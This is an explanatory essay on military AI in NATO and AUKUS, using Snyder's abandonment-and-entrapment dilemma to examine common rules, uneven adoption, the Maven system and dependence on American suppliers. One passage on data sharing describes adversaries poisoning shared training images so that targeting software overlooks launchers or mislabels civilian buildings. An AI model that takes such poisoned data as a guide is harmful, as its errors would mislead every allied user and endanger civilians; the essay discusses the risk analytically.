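# Military AI in NATO and AUKUS: Unequal Adoption and the Risk of Entrapment

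## Why allies fear both being left behind and being drawn in

Governments develop and use military artificial intelligence (AI) together through NATO and AUKUS. NATO, the North Atlantic Treaty Organization, is a defence alliance of 32 European and North American countries, founded in 1949. AUKUS is a partnership that Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States announced in 2021 to equip Australia with nuclear-powered submarines and to develop other advanced military technology, including AI. Military AI is software that takes over work from soldiers and analysts, from picking out vehicles in drone video to steering a weapon. Members of both groups are adopting it at different speeds and under different national rules while connecting their forces more closely.

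Lin-Greenberg (2020) points out in *Allies and Artificial Intelligence* that a broad coalition makes an operation look more legitimate and lets its members divide the work. To get these benefits, allies build joint command networks and buy weapons that work together, but this leaves each member less free to decide separately. If one country's radar supplies the target data for another country's missiles, the government that owns the radar has a part in strikes that it might never have ordered. It can cut the link, but its partner has planned around the data and would lose it in the middle of a fight, which the partner would find hard to tell from desertion. A country with little AI worries instead that if its forces cannot connect, they may have no role in the operation, and their government may have little say in how it is run.

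Alliance scholars described most of this dilemma long before anyone connected it with AI. The standard account comes from the American political scientist Glenn Snyder.

### Snyder's alliance security dilemma

*The Security Dilemma in Alliance Politics* (Snyder, 1984) applies the security dilemma, an existing idea about enemies, to allies. In the ordinary security dilemma, a state arms only to defend itself, but its neighbours cannot be sure of that and arm in turn, leaving everyone poorer and no safer. Snyder insisted that the dilemma is the state's choice between two options that both have bad consequences, not the arms race that may follow.

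Fears of abandonment and entrapment both affect how far a state supports its ally. Abandonment is an ally's failure to give the support its partner expected, either by leaving the alliance or by staying in it and withholding help. Entrapment is being drawn into a conflict over an ally's interests that one does not share, or shares only in part. Snyder credited both concepts to Michael Mandelbaum, who had used them in a 1981 book on nuclear weapons.

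The alliance security dilemma is Snyder's thesis that steps which reduce the risk of abandonment tend to raise the risk of entrapment, and vice versa. A government that fears abandonment makes its own commitment firmer, hoping for loyalty in return. Its ally then has less reason to look for other partners. But the ally also knows it will have support in a war, so it can be more stubborn with the adversary, which makes a war over the ally's quarrels more likely. If the government hedges instead, the ally grows more careful but also starts to wonder whether the alliance is worth having.

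The dilemma is worse because the adversary is also watching. Snyder observed that a vague commitment gives a government more bargaining power over its ally, while a firm and explicit one gives it more leverage over its opponent. A government that wants to restrain its ally and deter its opponent therefore needs its commitment to be both vague and firm. Snyder's main historical case was Europe between 1904 and 1914. Sir Edward Grey, the British foreign secretary, could see that Britain's tightening ties with France and Russia were provoking Germany, but he did little about it because he feared that France and Russia would abandon Britain if he tried.

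The severity of the dilemma depends partly on how much the allies need each other. Snyder distinguished direct dependence, the need for an ally's military help, from indirect dependence, a strategic interest in keeping the ally out of enemy hands. In 1984, NATO's European members depended directly on the United States. The United States did not need European armies in the same way, but it depended on its allies indirectly because it could not let the Soviet Union take control of Western Europe. Direct dependence increases a state's fear of abandonment. Indirect dependence makes it hard for even a very strong state to abandon an ally, and the weaker ally knows this.

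The wording of the commitment also matters. An explicit promise reassures the ally that relies on it because it is harder to escape, but it can still be limited. A treaty can, for example, promise help only against an unprovoked attack. *Do Alliances and Partnerships Entangle the United States in Conflict?* (Priebe, Rooney and colleagues, 2021) reports that Washington has used such conditions with allies that it thought might drag it into a war.

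Shared interests can reduce both fears at once. If two countries care equally about an island, neither needs much persuading to defend it, and neither is fighting the other's war. But allies with a common enemy do not always have the same interests at stake. *Navigating the Twin Risks in Alliance Security Dilemma* (Peh, Park and Paik, 2026) notes that allies facing the same opponent may still want different policies towards it.

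The trade-off seems less strict than Rubin (2026) suggests. *High, Dry and Allied* treats it as automatic, so that when one risk falls, the other rises. Peh and colleagues allow that a member of a very solid alliance can keep its distance with little danger of being abandoned, and Snyder thought Cold War NATO was roughly like this. The Europeans had no other protector and the Americans had too much at stake to leave, so the members could quarrel openly. Doubts about American protection should therefore sharpen the dilemma, and such doubts have grown. Rubin cites President Trump's past suggestions that the United States might not defend allies who miss their spending targets.

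### An example with two allies

Eastland and Westland are two hypothetical allies. Eastland borders the adversary, would have hours to react to an attack, and wants help that is certain and quick. Westland lies an ocean away, would have weeks to react, and wants to decide when the time comes. The adversary now demands that Eastland withdraw from a disputed strip of sea that matters very little to Westland.

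If Westland has promised to back Eastland whatever happens, Eastland has no reason to compromise over the strip. If Westland has promised next to nothing, the adversary has no reason to hold back. Zagare and Kilgour (2006), in *The Deterrence-Versus-Restraint Dilemma in Extended Deterrence*, objected that Snyder analysed these two problems as separate games, and only informally. They combined them in one game with three players, which fits the example:

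1. The adversary makes its demand or leaves things as they are.
2. Eastland gives way or holds firm.
3. If Eastland holds firm, Westland supports it or does not.
4. With Westland's support behind Eastland, the adversary backs down or fights. Without that support Eastland loses the dispute, and then it either stays in the alliance or leaves.

Zagare and Kilgour give the outcomes illustrative values. For Westland, the outcome is worth 8 if the adversary backs down, 2 if Eastland loses but stays in the alliance, 1 if there is war, and 0 if Eastland loses and leaves. Westland would therefore rather see Eastland lose than go to war, unless the loss would make Eastland leave the alliance.

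Now suppose Westland is sure that the adversary will fight. Support is then worth 1. Refusal is worth 2 if Eastland stays and 0 if it leaves, which averages 2 − 2*p*, where *p* is the chance that Eastland leaves. Support is the better choice once *p* is above one half. Westland's fear of abandonment then leads to the entrapment it also fears, because it goes to war over a strip of sea that it would have preferred to give up.

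The calculation changes if the adversary may be bluffing. If *b* is the chance that it backs down, support is worth 8*b* + (1 − *b*), or 1 + 7*b*. Refusal is worth at most 2, so support is the better choice whenever *b* is above one seventh, however loyal Eastland is. Even a modest hope that the adversary is bluffing is therefore enough to make Westland give its support, and if that hope is wrong, Westland is in a war.

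The numbers are made up, and the model rests on strong assumptions (an abandoned Eastland cannot fight on alone, for instance), but the general result is still useful. An unequivocal commitment works only if the exposed ally's threat to leave is highly credible. Otherwise, Westland does best to leave its support uncertain, which will sometimes both deter the adversary and restrain Eastland. This uncertainty always fails against an adversary that would rather fight than back down, which is how Zagare and Kilgour see Germany in 1914.

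Much of the literature considers entrapment only as a risk to the stronger and safer ally. Peh and colleagues argue that weaker allies can strongly fear both abandonment and entrapment at once, since they have fewer means of preventing either. Their example is Japan in the late 1950s. The United States had bases there, and the security treaty gave Japan no way to influence how American forces were used. Japanese leaders feared that the bases would draw their country into an American conflict with the Soviet Union or China. Shared data networks raise a similar worry, because a country can host part of an ally's military system without having a say in its use.

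### Entrapment and entanglement

Snyder defines entrapment broadly. A state is entrapped whenever it is in a conflict over interests it does not share, however it got there. Later writers have tended to use the word more narrowly. Rubin limits it to cases where a reckless ally, counting on its partner's support, starts what is really an offensive war.

In many other cases, a state is drawn into a conflict by its own commitments or concern for its reputation, even though its ally has done nothing reckless. This is called entanglement. The Strategist's *How allies pull the US toward nuclear conflict* gives the example of the 1958 Taiwan Strait crisis, when China began shelling the islands of Quemoy and Matsu and threatened to invade them. The United States had deliberately kept its commitment vague so that Taipei could not start a war on its behalf. It still faced pressure to act, because leaders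 also worry that inaction will damage their credibility. Across the historical record, Priebe and colleagues found that entanglement had contributed to several American wars, but that scholars had identified no American war caused by an emboldened ally.

The distinction matters because the remedies differ. A government can guard against a reckless ally by attaching conditions to its help or threatening to withhold it. These measures do little about entanglement, which arises from what the government itself has promised or supplied. A country that has provided the data for a partner's operation may feel bound to see the operation through even if the partner does nothing wrong.

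### What NATO and AUKUS members have promised

Under Article 5 of the North Atlantic Treaty, an armed attack on one member in Europe or North America counts as an attack on all, and each must assist by taking "such action as it deems necessary, including the use of armed force". This is looser than the promise to go to war for one another that Article 5 is often said to contain. Each government judges for itself what assistance is necessary, and could send an armoured division or medical supplies. This discretion protects members against entrapment, but it also leaves the exposed ones worrying about abandonment. Because of the geographical limit, an attack on American forces in the western Pacific would not by itself trigger Article 5.

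NATO members decide by consensus, discussing a proposal until nobody objects rather than voting on it, so any one of them can block a NATO operation. But a member cannot block another member from using its own forces, alone or with a few willing partners. This gap matters for entrapment because an ally's national operation may run on the same data and software as NATO operations.

AUKUS is a technology partnership with no mutual defence clause, so it does not oblige Australia, Britain and the United States to fight for one another. Other treaties create some defence commitments between them. Britain and the United States are both in NATO, and Australia and the United States have had a security treaty since 1951. The AI work in AUKUS falls under its second part, Pillar II, which develops advanced capabilities other than the submarines.

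AUKUS has no defence clause, but that does not rule out entrapment. *How to entrap your protector*, a study of the Crimean War crisis of 1853, describes how a weaker state can deliberately court defeat so that a stronger one has to step in. It argues that this works best in informal partnerships because, unlike treaties, they do not define where the obligation to help ends, so support can grow in small steps until it is too late to stop. AUKUS fits this description only in part, since it is public and its members have written agreements about the submarines.

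### The military AI that matters here

The kill chain is the sequence from detecting a target to striking it and assessing the result. American forces usually break it into six steps: find, fix (establish exactly where the target is), track, target (choose the weapon and get approval), engage and assess. In an alliance, different countries may carry out different steps, which requires interoperability, the ability of their forces and systems to exchange data and operate together. Matching radios and file formats is the easier part. Lin-Greenberg stresses that governments are also reluctant to share sensitive intelligence, and AI systems need a great deal of data.

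Image analysis is one of the early steps. Software trained on many labelled pictures searches satellite images or drone video for objects such as military vehicles, and finds them far faster than human analysts could. The US Defense Department's Project Maven set out to do this with drone video.

A decision support system is software that gathers and analyses data and may recommend targets or actions to a commander. A person still makes the decision, at least formally, but bases it on information the software has put together. When several allies use the same system, they may all be relying on the same information, including any errors in it.

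Autonomous weapons can identify and attack targets without human intervention, so a single machine can carry out most of the steps in an attack. They get most of the public attention, though Lin-Greenberg noted in 2020 that armed forces used AI far more often for routine tasks. In a survey that Lin-Greenberg cites, 72 percent of Germans and 74 percent of South Koreans opposed the use of autonomous weapons, compared with 52 percent of Americans. Germany and South Korea host American troops, and their governments might object if the United States wanted to use these weapons from their territory.

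## The common rules: NATO's principles and the 2023 Political Declaration

NATO members agreed on six principles for military AI in 2021. In 2023 the United States launched a declaration on it, which many other countries have endorsed, including both its AUKUS partners. Common rules could ease both fears that divide allies. A government that knows how its partners test and supervise their AI can connect to their systems with less worry about the consequences, and a country with little AI knows what standard it must meet to take part. The rules can only ease these fears if they are specific and the strongest member follows them.

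### NATO's strategy and its six principles

NATO's defence ministers agreed on the alliance's first AI strategy on 21 October 2021, and NATO (2021) released a summary with the announcement. The full strategy is not public, as the Montreal AI Ethics Institute has pointed out, so outsiders cannot tell whether it contains stricter or more detailed rules than the summary.

In the summary, NATO gives the strategy four aims. Allies should set an example of responsible use, adopt AI faster and in ways that keep their forces interoperable, protect their own AI technology, and guard against malicious use by others. The first two aims can conflict, because careful testing takes time. The Principles of Responsible Use apply to every type of AI application that allies or NATO itself develop or consider for deployment:

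- Lawfulness. Allies develop and use AI in accordance with national and international law, including humanitarian law (the law of armed conflict) and human rights law where they apply.
- Responsibility and accountability. People apply "appropriate levels of judgment and care", and there is always a human being who is clearly responsible.
- Explainability and traceability. Applications are understandable and transparent to an appropriate degree, and NATO or national authorities have ways to verify and validate them.
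- Reliability. Each application has explicit, well-defined uses, and tests cover its safety, security and robustness in those uses for as long as it is in service.
- Governability. Operators can interact with a system appropriately, detect unintended consequences, and disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways.
- Bias mitigation. Developers and users take active steps to minimise unintended bias in applications and data.

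The word "appropriate" leaves each government a lot of discretion. The summary also describes the principles as a baseline that does not supersede existing national or international obligations. An ally with stricter national rules can therefore keep them, but its partners have no duty to match them.

In October 2022, NATO set up a Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board to put the principles into practice. Each member nominates one expert from government, academia, industry or civil society. NATO (2022) tasked the board with writing toolkits and a certification standard for responsible AI. The standard covers how a team builds and checks a system. People who run AI projects inside NATO's organisation periodically assess themselves against the principles, and they must comply with the standard once the board issues it. All of this is voluntary for national governments. NATO also told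 the board not to raise "unnecessary barriers" to adopting AI quickly. The board can advise members that want help, but it cannot stop them from fielding a system.

NATO revised the strategy in 2024, after generative AI, which produces text, code and images, had spread widely. The six principles stayed the same. The revision calls it vital to start using the new technologies as soon as possible where they are applicable. It also plans an alliance-wide system of testing, evaluation, verification and validation, which would draw on test centres affiliated with DIANA, NATO's innovation accelerator. It says members should take measurable steps to build AI into their own forces through the NATO Defence Planning Process, in which the alliance agrees on what each member's forces should be able to do, and it aims for growing interoperability between all AI systems in the alliance. The revision lists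 accountability in teams of humans and machines only as one of several issues that merit NATO's attention. NATO was thus encouraging members to connect their AI systems before it had settled who would be accountable for the results.

### The Political Declaration

The US State Department unveiled the Political Declaration on 16 February 2023 in The Hague, at the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). The Netherlands and South Korea started the REAIM summits, but the Declaration was a separate American initiative. According to *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* (2023), the Declaration and NATO's principles both closely follow the ethical principles that the Pentagon adopted for its own AI in 2020.

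Many governments wanted a binding treaty on autonomous weapons, but the United States opposed one and preferred voluntary good practice. An official of the campaign group Stop Killer Robots called the Declaration "the most backwards position seen from any state, in years". The Declaration's first text listed twelve practices. By October 2023, the United States had not announced any endorsing states.

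The United States then revised the text. The new version, which AGORA's *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy* (2023), an entry in a database of AI policy documents, dates to 9 November 2023, has ten measures. Three concern how governments organise themselves: their armed forces should adopt the principles, they should take steps such as legal reviews to keep their use of AI lawful, and senior officials should oversee applications with serious consequences, including weapons. Two concern personnel, who should exercise appropriate care and have enough training to resist automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output without thinking. The other five concern the systems. States should minimise unintended bias, use methods and data that their own defence personnel can audit, give each system well-defined uses, test it rigorously throughout its life,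 and have safeguards against failure, such as a way to switch it off.

Endorsements came quickly after the revision. A Defense Department news item on the 315th Airlift Wing's website reported 47 endorsing states in November 2023. Akin Gump's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024) put the number at 54 the following March.

Some web pages wrongly list China among the declaration's endorsers. Wang, reporting for the South China Morning Post in November 2023, noted China's absence. China did endorse a different document from the same summit in The Hague, the "call to action", which is probably the source of the mistake.

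The Declaration is not legally binding, and Steene and Jenks (2023), in *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, stress that it adds nothing to a state's obligations under international law. Both worked for the Pentagon, Steene had helped to develop the text, and they wrote to promote it, so they had no reason to play down its force. They also explain that "military AI capabilities" includes not only weapons but also decision support systems, software that combines intelligence data, and even payroll. The auditing measure gives only a state's own defence personnel access to the data and design documents, so a country that relies on an ally's software gets no right to inspect it.

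### What the revision removed

The February text called on states to keep human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. The final *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* does not mention nuclear weapons, and neither does the summary of NATO's strategy. Wider support may have required dropping the clause. According to Just Security's *The Third Summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM)*, China rejected the outcome of the 2024 REAIM summit mainly because of similar language on human involvement in nuclear decisions.

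Two other changes matter more for everyday cooperation between allies. The February text, as extracted in Inside Unmanned Systems' *State Department Issues Declaration on Military Use of AI and Autonomy*, includes a clause under which states would discuss how to apply the practices to their exports of military AI. The November version omits this clause, although many allies buy their systems from the United States. The February text also called on states to design systems that they could disengage or deactivate. The November text mentions this ability only as an example of an appropriate safeguard.

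The 2023 Political Declaration and NATO's principles overlap heavily. Both call for lawful use, defined purposes, testing, safeguards and less bias, but neither has any means of enforcement. The Declaration is more explicit about senior oversight and training, while NATO's text allows for checks by NATO as well as by each country. All three AUKUS members have accepted the Declaration, but NATO's principles don't cover Australia.

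The Declaration was supposed to grow through regular meetings. In March 2024 the State Department hosted 161 participants from 60 countries, and the endorsing states planned three working groups, chaired by Austria, Bahrain, Canada, Portugal and the United States. Just Security reports that the process stopped when the US administration changed in 2025. The endorsements formally stand because the text has no expiry date, but the United States, which wrote it, no longer leads any work to carry it out. Horowitz and Kahn suggest in *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation* that the REAIM summits could take over some of the Declaration's practical work, such as helping countries with less experience.

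### The split at A Coruña

The third REAIM summit took place in A Coruña, Spain, on 4 and 5 February 2026. Like the first two, it produced a non-binding document for governments to endorse, but support was much lower.

| Summit | Outcome document | Endorsing states | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, 2023 | Call to Action | 57 | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, 2024 | Blueprint for Action | More than 60 | Yes | No |
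| A Coruña, 2026 | Pathways to Action | 35 at the close, 40 by 26 February | No | No |

The 35 were among 85 countries that attended, according to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026). The count of 40 comes from *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), a commentary from RSIS, a Singaporean school of international studies.

The document, *Pathways to Action* (REAIM, 2026), is more practical than either of the older texts. It recommends audit trails, clear chains of command, and rules of engagement that make people accountable for decisions involving AI. It also recommends that decision support systems support human judgement, not replace it. Under its recommendations, governments should share information on their national policies and oversight where national security allows, and consider arrangements for communicating in a crisis. Dawn reported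 that some delegates were uncomfortable endorsing anything so concrete. Others hesitated because they did not know where relations between Europe and the United States were heading.

A later list from Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *A Coruña Declaration* (2026), shows 45 endorsing countries, including Australia and 24 NATO members, Britain among them. The eight NATO members missing are the United States, Poland, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Slovakia, Montenegro and North Macedonia. Horowitz and Kahn argue that countries unsure of their standing with Washington find it hard to sign principles that Washington might oppose. Poland and the Baltic states, which border Russia and depend heavily on American protection, would fit both that explanation and Snyder's idea of direct dependence. But Finland and Norway also border Russia, and both endorsed the document.

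### The case for speed and the case for accountability

On 9 January 2026, a few weeks before the summit, the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, issued its *Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (Department of War, 2026). It argues that military AI is a race and therefore "speed wins". It also states that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where alignment means how well an AI system does what people intend. The strategy orders officials to make the latest commercial models available to the forces within 30 days of public release, and it lists testing and certification among the areas where they should remove obstacles. A new board can waive any requirement that is not in a statute. Contracts for AI services must allow "any lawful use". One of seven flagship projects will develop AI agents for battle management,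 from planning a campaign to carrying out the kill chain. The strategy mentions allies in only one sentence, as a source of access, capabilities, investment and insight.

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, is more cautious. Two of its four pillars, adoption and adaptation, aim to get commercial AI into use quickly. The third, assurance, requires AI that is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and calls for rigorous testing. The fourth, accountability, makes commanders answerable, but mostly for protecting free speech, privacy and civil liberties at home. The memorandum does not address accountability to allies, although it orders the secretary of state to prepare a strategy for working with them against threats from foreign AI.

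The same memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomous weapons. The 2023 version requires senior officials to review most such weapons before development and again before fielding. The deadline passed in early September. Tan (2026), in a Chinese-language Xinhua report drawing on the Washington Post, wrote that the government had still not published a new version by late September. Allies therefore could not yet check which American rules would apply to a joint operation.

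The American position has a serious case behind it. The White House argues that competitors are already deploying autonomous technology with little regard for human oversight, and that AI can spare civilians by making operations more precise. If that is right, an alliance that adopts AI slowly and carefully could lose a war to a less careful opponent that moves faster. Dutch defence minister Ruben Brekelmans accepted part of this argument at A Coruña. He said governments face a "prisoner's dilemma" because they want responsible limits but do not want to be the only ones bound by them. But he concluded that faster development makes work on responsible use more urgent.

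*Europeanising NATO* (ICDS, 2026), from an Estonian research institute, argues that Europeans do not treat speed as an end in itself and care more about whether AI is safe, transparent and accountable. They had assumed that American policy would stay within the NATO consensus, and that the AI-enabled weapons they bought from the United States would comply with the agreed principles. In the institute's view, Washington has since dropped many of the concerns behind NATO's strategy. That is a little overstated, given the assurance pillar of NSPM-11. But European buyers have little other protection if their assumption proves wrong, because the Declaration no longer contains the clause on exports.

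American speed and European caution explain only part of the division. *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (Cole and Wilkinson, 2026) reports that the new British government has reinforced its ambitions for military AI, and ICDS itself wants Europeans to deploy AI faster. American opposition to a binding treaty on autonomous weapons also predates Trump. In May 2023 the Biden administration, with Australia, Britain, Canada, Poland and others, proposed draft articles meant to clarify existing law.

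The United States has become less willing to accept commitments on military AI, even in texts with no legal force. In October 2025 it voted against a UN resolution on responsible military AI that it had previously supported, warning of "centralized control" over the technology and over American forces. NV's *U.S. and Russia remove ethical safeguards from draft U.N. agreement* (2026) relays a Washington Post report that in September American and Russian negotiators removed several safeguards from a draft on autonomous weapons. According to Tan's fuller account, these included human review of AI-identified targets and a requirement that systems work predictably and reliably. Reliability is one of the six principles the United States accepted in NATO. Le Poidevin's *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons* (2026) reported in November that both countries were likely to oppose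 negotiations on binding rules.

### Two allies in one operation

Suppose that Eastland and Westland, the two hypothetical allies, both follow NATO's principles and have endorsed the Declaration. They are running a joint operation with shared software that finds missile launchers in drone video. Eastland, the more exposed of the two, installs each new version after a quick national test. Westland's law forbids its forces to act on a new version's output until its own experts have tested that version, which takes two months. Eastland installs an update in the middle of the operation.

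Eastland's national test is enough under NATO's reliability principle, which accepts testing through NATO "and/or" national procedures. The Declaration calls for "appropriate and rigorous" testing and leaves each government to decide what that means. Westland might ask to see Eastland's test data, but the auditing measure gives it no right to them. The governability principle provides for switching off a system that shows unintended behaviour, but this software is doing what Eastland intends.

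The remaining principle is lawfulness, under which each ally follows its own law. Westland must therefore stop using the software or change its law. If it stops, Eastland may see this as abandonment. If it relaxes its law, it gives up a safeguard against being drawn into a strike based on an error that its own experts might have caught. The common rules do not resolve the alliance security dilemma that Westland already faced.

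The common rules still do some good. Both allies should have tested the software in some form, trained their operators and defined what the software is for. If Eastland began using it to identify a completely different kind of target, Westland could object on agreed grounds. The A Coruña document, which the United States has not endorsed, would help a little more because its endorsers should tell each other about their national policies. Westland might then have learned of the problem before the operation began.

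General principles were arguably never meant to run operations. Allies have long fought side by side under different national rules, and in Afghanistan many governments attached "national caveats" that restricted what their troops could do. But a caveat is harder to apply to data already in a shared system, where a partner may act on them within minutes, than to a country's own soldiers. Oktenli (2026), in *The Alliance Has No Common Answer To A Machine-Speed Question*, argues that NATO has standardised its machines but not the authority under which they act, including whose threshold for a lethal strike applies when allies disagree.

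## What the allies share: NATO's Maven system and AUKUS Pillar II

Allies argue over when to act on an AI system's output only if they can all use the system, and many NATO members have little military AI of their own. In 2020, Lin-Greenberg's *Allies and Artificial Intelligence* warned that alliances would divide into AI "haves" and "have-nots". It cited a ranking that put Britain, Germany and the United States high on readiness for AI, and Spain, Turkey and Montenegro lower. Many of NATO's poorer members were spending on conventional forces and on replacing Cold War equipment. If AI becomes necessary for fighting, the "have-nots" will have less to contribute, so the "haves" will have to do more and may resent it.

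NATO had a similar problem in its 1999 air war over Kosovo. Many members had few precision-guided bombs and missiles, and often had not trained their crews to use them, so a handful of allies carried out most of the campaign. An air force can fix that problem with enough money and training. Catching up on AI is harder because it also takes data, and much of the useful data belongs to other governments.

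### Why data is harder to share than weapons

Image-analysis software needs many pictures to learn from, and then a steady supply of new ones in a format it can read. Allies have long shared intelligence, but mostly as finished reports that leave out technical details. Lin-Greenberg points out that AI may need raw files in far larger quantities, and these files can reveal what a country's satellites and sensors can detect.

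Governments also worry about what their partners will do with the data they share. In an example from Lin-Greenberg that did not involve AI, Turkey may have used intelligence shared for the fight against Islamic State to target Kurdish forces in northern Syria. If so, the countries that supplied the intelligence contributed to attacks they had not agreed to.

Even willing governments face technical obstacles. *NATO's digital arsenal*, from the European Council on Foreign Relations (ECFR), describes the limits of Link 16, NATO's secure standard for exchanging battlefield data. A radar on Link 16 must turn its echoes into confirmed "tracks", such as an aircraft, before it can send them, and it discards echoes it cannot identify. Newer AI systems work best with the raw data. A computer that combined raw echoes from several countries' radars might find an aircraft that no single radar could.

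Sharing the evidence also exposes each ally to the others' security failures. An adversary could break into the files of the member with the weakest security and "poison" them with false or altered images. Lin-Greenberg cites an academic experiment in which researchers used poisoned data to make software mistake stop signs for speed limit signs. A poisoned military system might overlook missile launchers or label a civilian building as military, and every ally using the system could make the same mistake. The article gives no case of this happening to an alliance, so the risk is plausible but unproven.

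### What Maven does and who can use it

NATO's main tool for bringing together its scattered data is the Maven Smart System, made by the American company Palantir. It collects data from satellites, radars and other sensors and gives officers a single picture of the battlefield (Gray, 2026, *Palantir says it cannot shut off NATO AI system*). It also connects separate command systems, so officers working on intelligence, targeting and current operations can use the same data. The AI models inside it are replaceable. According to NATO (2026), the platform already supports models from France's Mistral and America's Meta, with more planned.

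Breaking Defense's *NATO picks Palantir's Maven AI for military planning amid trans-Atlantic tension* (2025) reported that NATO finalised its purchase of Maven on 25 March 2025 without disclosing the price. The process took six months from setting out the requirement, and NATO called it one of its fastest purchases ever, according to DefenseScoop. By March 2026 the software was running at NATO's military headquarters in Belgium and at a joint command in the Netherlands. Vice Admiral James Morley, deputy commander of a third headquarters that was about to receive it, told Janes that NATO was still "at the foothills" of understanding what the software could do.

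On 22 June 2026, the system reached what NATO calls full technical operational capability, meaning that it met all the requirements of Allied Command Operations. NATO has also cleared it for the alliance's classified network, so staff can use it in real missions as well as exercises. But in Forces News' *Melting the frozen middle*, published in November, Colonel Arnel David, the American officer who directs NATO's Task Force Maven, said that although the generals and admirals were convinced, many mid-ranking officers would rather stick with PowerPoint.

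All 32 members have access to NATO's copy of Maven. An officer from Montenegro at a NATO headquarters can therefore work with the same software as an American colleague, even if Montenegro has nothing like it at home. This goes some way towards closing the gap that Lin-Greenberg described. But it doesn't equip Montenegro's own forces, which would need their own software, data connections and trained staff. Each government decides separately whether to buy those, and governments have made very different choices:

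| Country | Software for its own forces | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Maven | Core military software, used in this year's war with Iran |
| Poland | Maven | Signed a contract in November |
| Netherlands | Some Palantir software | Wants a European alternative within two years |
| France | Arcadia, a national platform | Plans to have a version ready for the field by mid-2027 |
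| Germany | Not yet chosen | Plans to deploy a system from 2027 |

Adamowski (2026) reports the Polish contract in *Poland picks Palantir's Maven to power military decision-making with AI*. Udinmwen (2026) puts its value at $300 million in *Poland is bringing Palantir into every military branch*. *European defense firms challenge Palantir as militaries seek US alternatives*, a November Reuters report published by The Jerusalem Post, describes the other plans. It cites an unnamed source who said that Germany had left Palantir off its shortlist.

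Money explains only part of this pattern. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's top AI official, said that America's closest allies lack its resources, experience and scale, according to AInauten's *US allies lack resources to keep pace on AI*. That is surely true of the smaller members, but France and Germany could afford Maven and have decided against it, accepting a delay to avoid depending on an American company. Poland, which depends more on American protection, chose Maven.

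### Rules for the shared data

Task Force Maven has a partial solution for applying national caveats to shared data. In SIGNAL Media's *NATO's 'Digital Lethality Branch' Breaks Records in Drive for Alliance-Wide Interoperability*, the task force's AI chief, Lieutenant Colonel Ash Lubecke, explains that a country can mark an image "not for targeting". The software can then attach the restriction to the image file and keep the image out of the parts of the system where staff choose targets, so an officer who has forgotten the caveat or never heard of it cannot break it by accident.

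This is better protection than a line at the top of an email. A government that fears entrapment could share its images for general awareness but bar their use in strikes. But Lubecke's example is a single image, which is the easy case. Suppose an AI model uses that image and hundreds of others to estimate where an enemy brigade is heading, and a commander picks targets based on the estimate. The image would have helped direct the strike without ever appearing on a target list. The country that supplied it would need a rule covering both its data and whatever AI produces from it.

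NATO does not yet have such rules, according to Major General Paul Lynch, a British officer and one of its senior intelligence officials. *Policies needed to share AI-generated intel across NATO countries, official says* (Wentling, 2026) reports on a speech he gave in May. Members share even commercial intelligence, such as images bought from satellite companies, through "exceptions and workarounds". Lynch said NATO needs new policies on using data, guides to classifying it, contract frameworks, and rules on who may receive it.

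Lynch said AI makes this more complicated because allies must also know whose model processed the data, what it was trained on, what assumptions went into it and how confident it had to be. If one country's software labels an object a missile launcher at 60 percent confidence and another's requires 95 percent, the same symbol on a shared map means two different things. Lynch proposed a common AI model and interface for all of NATO. This would make the symbols consistent, but an error or a poisoned file in the common model would mislead every member at once. Using several models would let allies check one against another.

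### Depending on American suppliers

In October 2026, Ukraine reported that its Starshield terminals, which connect to SpaceX's satellites, had stopped working on fast-moving platforms. This hampered its use of interceptor drones. American and Ukrainian officials and Elon Musk gave conflicting explanations, but some European officials suspected a political motive because President Trump had just demanded that Ukraine stop hitting Russian oil refineries. They asked whether Washington could do the same to Maven.

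Louis Mosley, who runs Palantir's business in Europe, told Gray that there are "no kill switches" and that neither the company nor the US government can turn the software off. NATO's arrangements support this claim. Colonel David told SIGNAL Media that Maven runs on NATO's own servers and that NATO owns the data and controls all software updates. Both men have an interest in reassuring buyers, but their account is specific, and NATO's engineers could check it.

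An ally can lose the use of a system even without a kill switch. NATO decides when to install updates, but it relies on Palantir to write them. The software also needs data, much of which comes from American satellites and aircraft, and in March 2025 the United States temporarily stopped sharing intelligence with Ukraine. Suppliers can also withdraw for their own reasons, as Google did from the Pentagon's Project Maven after its employees protested against working on it.

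Washington has more direct control over the most capable AI models. *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes how allies sought access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos, which found weaknesses in classified American systems within hours during a government test. At first only a few countries, including Britain, could evaluate it. The US government then went back and forth between export controls and wider access for allies. Restricting access is risky for the United States too. If Lin-Greenberg is right that attackers will look for the alliance's weakest network, an ally that cannot use the best tools to find flaws in its own network endangers everyone connected to it.

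The main argument for relying on American suppliers is that their products already exist and work. Ukraine has used Maven widely against Russia. General Alexus Grynkewich, NATO's top commander, told Reuters that he had not found anything else that combines such varied data so flexibly. The source familiar with Germany's plans admitted that the systems on its shortlist would not match Palantir's, but expected them to do about 80 percent of what is needed within a year. That may be enough in peacetime, but a country that expects a Russian attack soon has reason to want the more capable system. European alternatives could also leave NATO with several systems that don't work together. GLOBSEC US Foundation's *AI and Allied Defence* calls this risk "unmanaged decoupling", as NATO prioritizes interoperability and the European Union control over its own technology.

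### What the Ankara summit agreed

NATO's leaders met in Ankara in July 2026 and covered all this in one sentence of *The Ankara Summit Declaration*. They announced that they were developing an "interoperable transatlantic warfighting cloud" and "adopting powerful AI models". A warfighting cloud is a shared network of data centres and software that forces can use during operations. The declaration does not specify a supplier, a technical standard, a budget for the cloud or a deadline.

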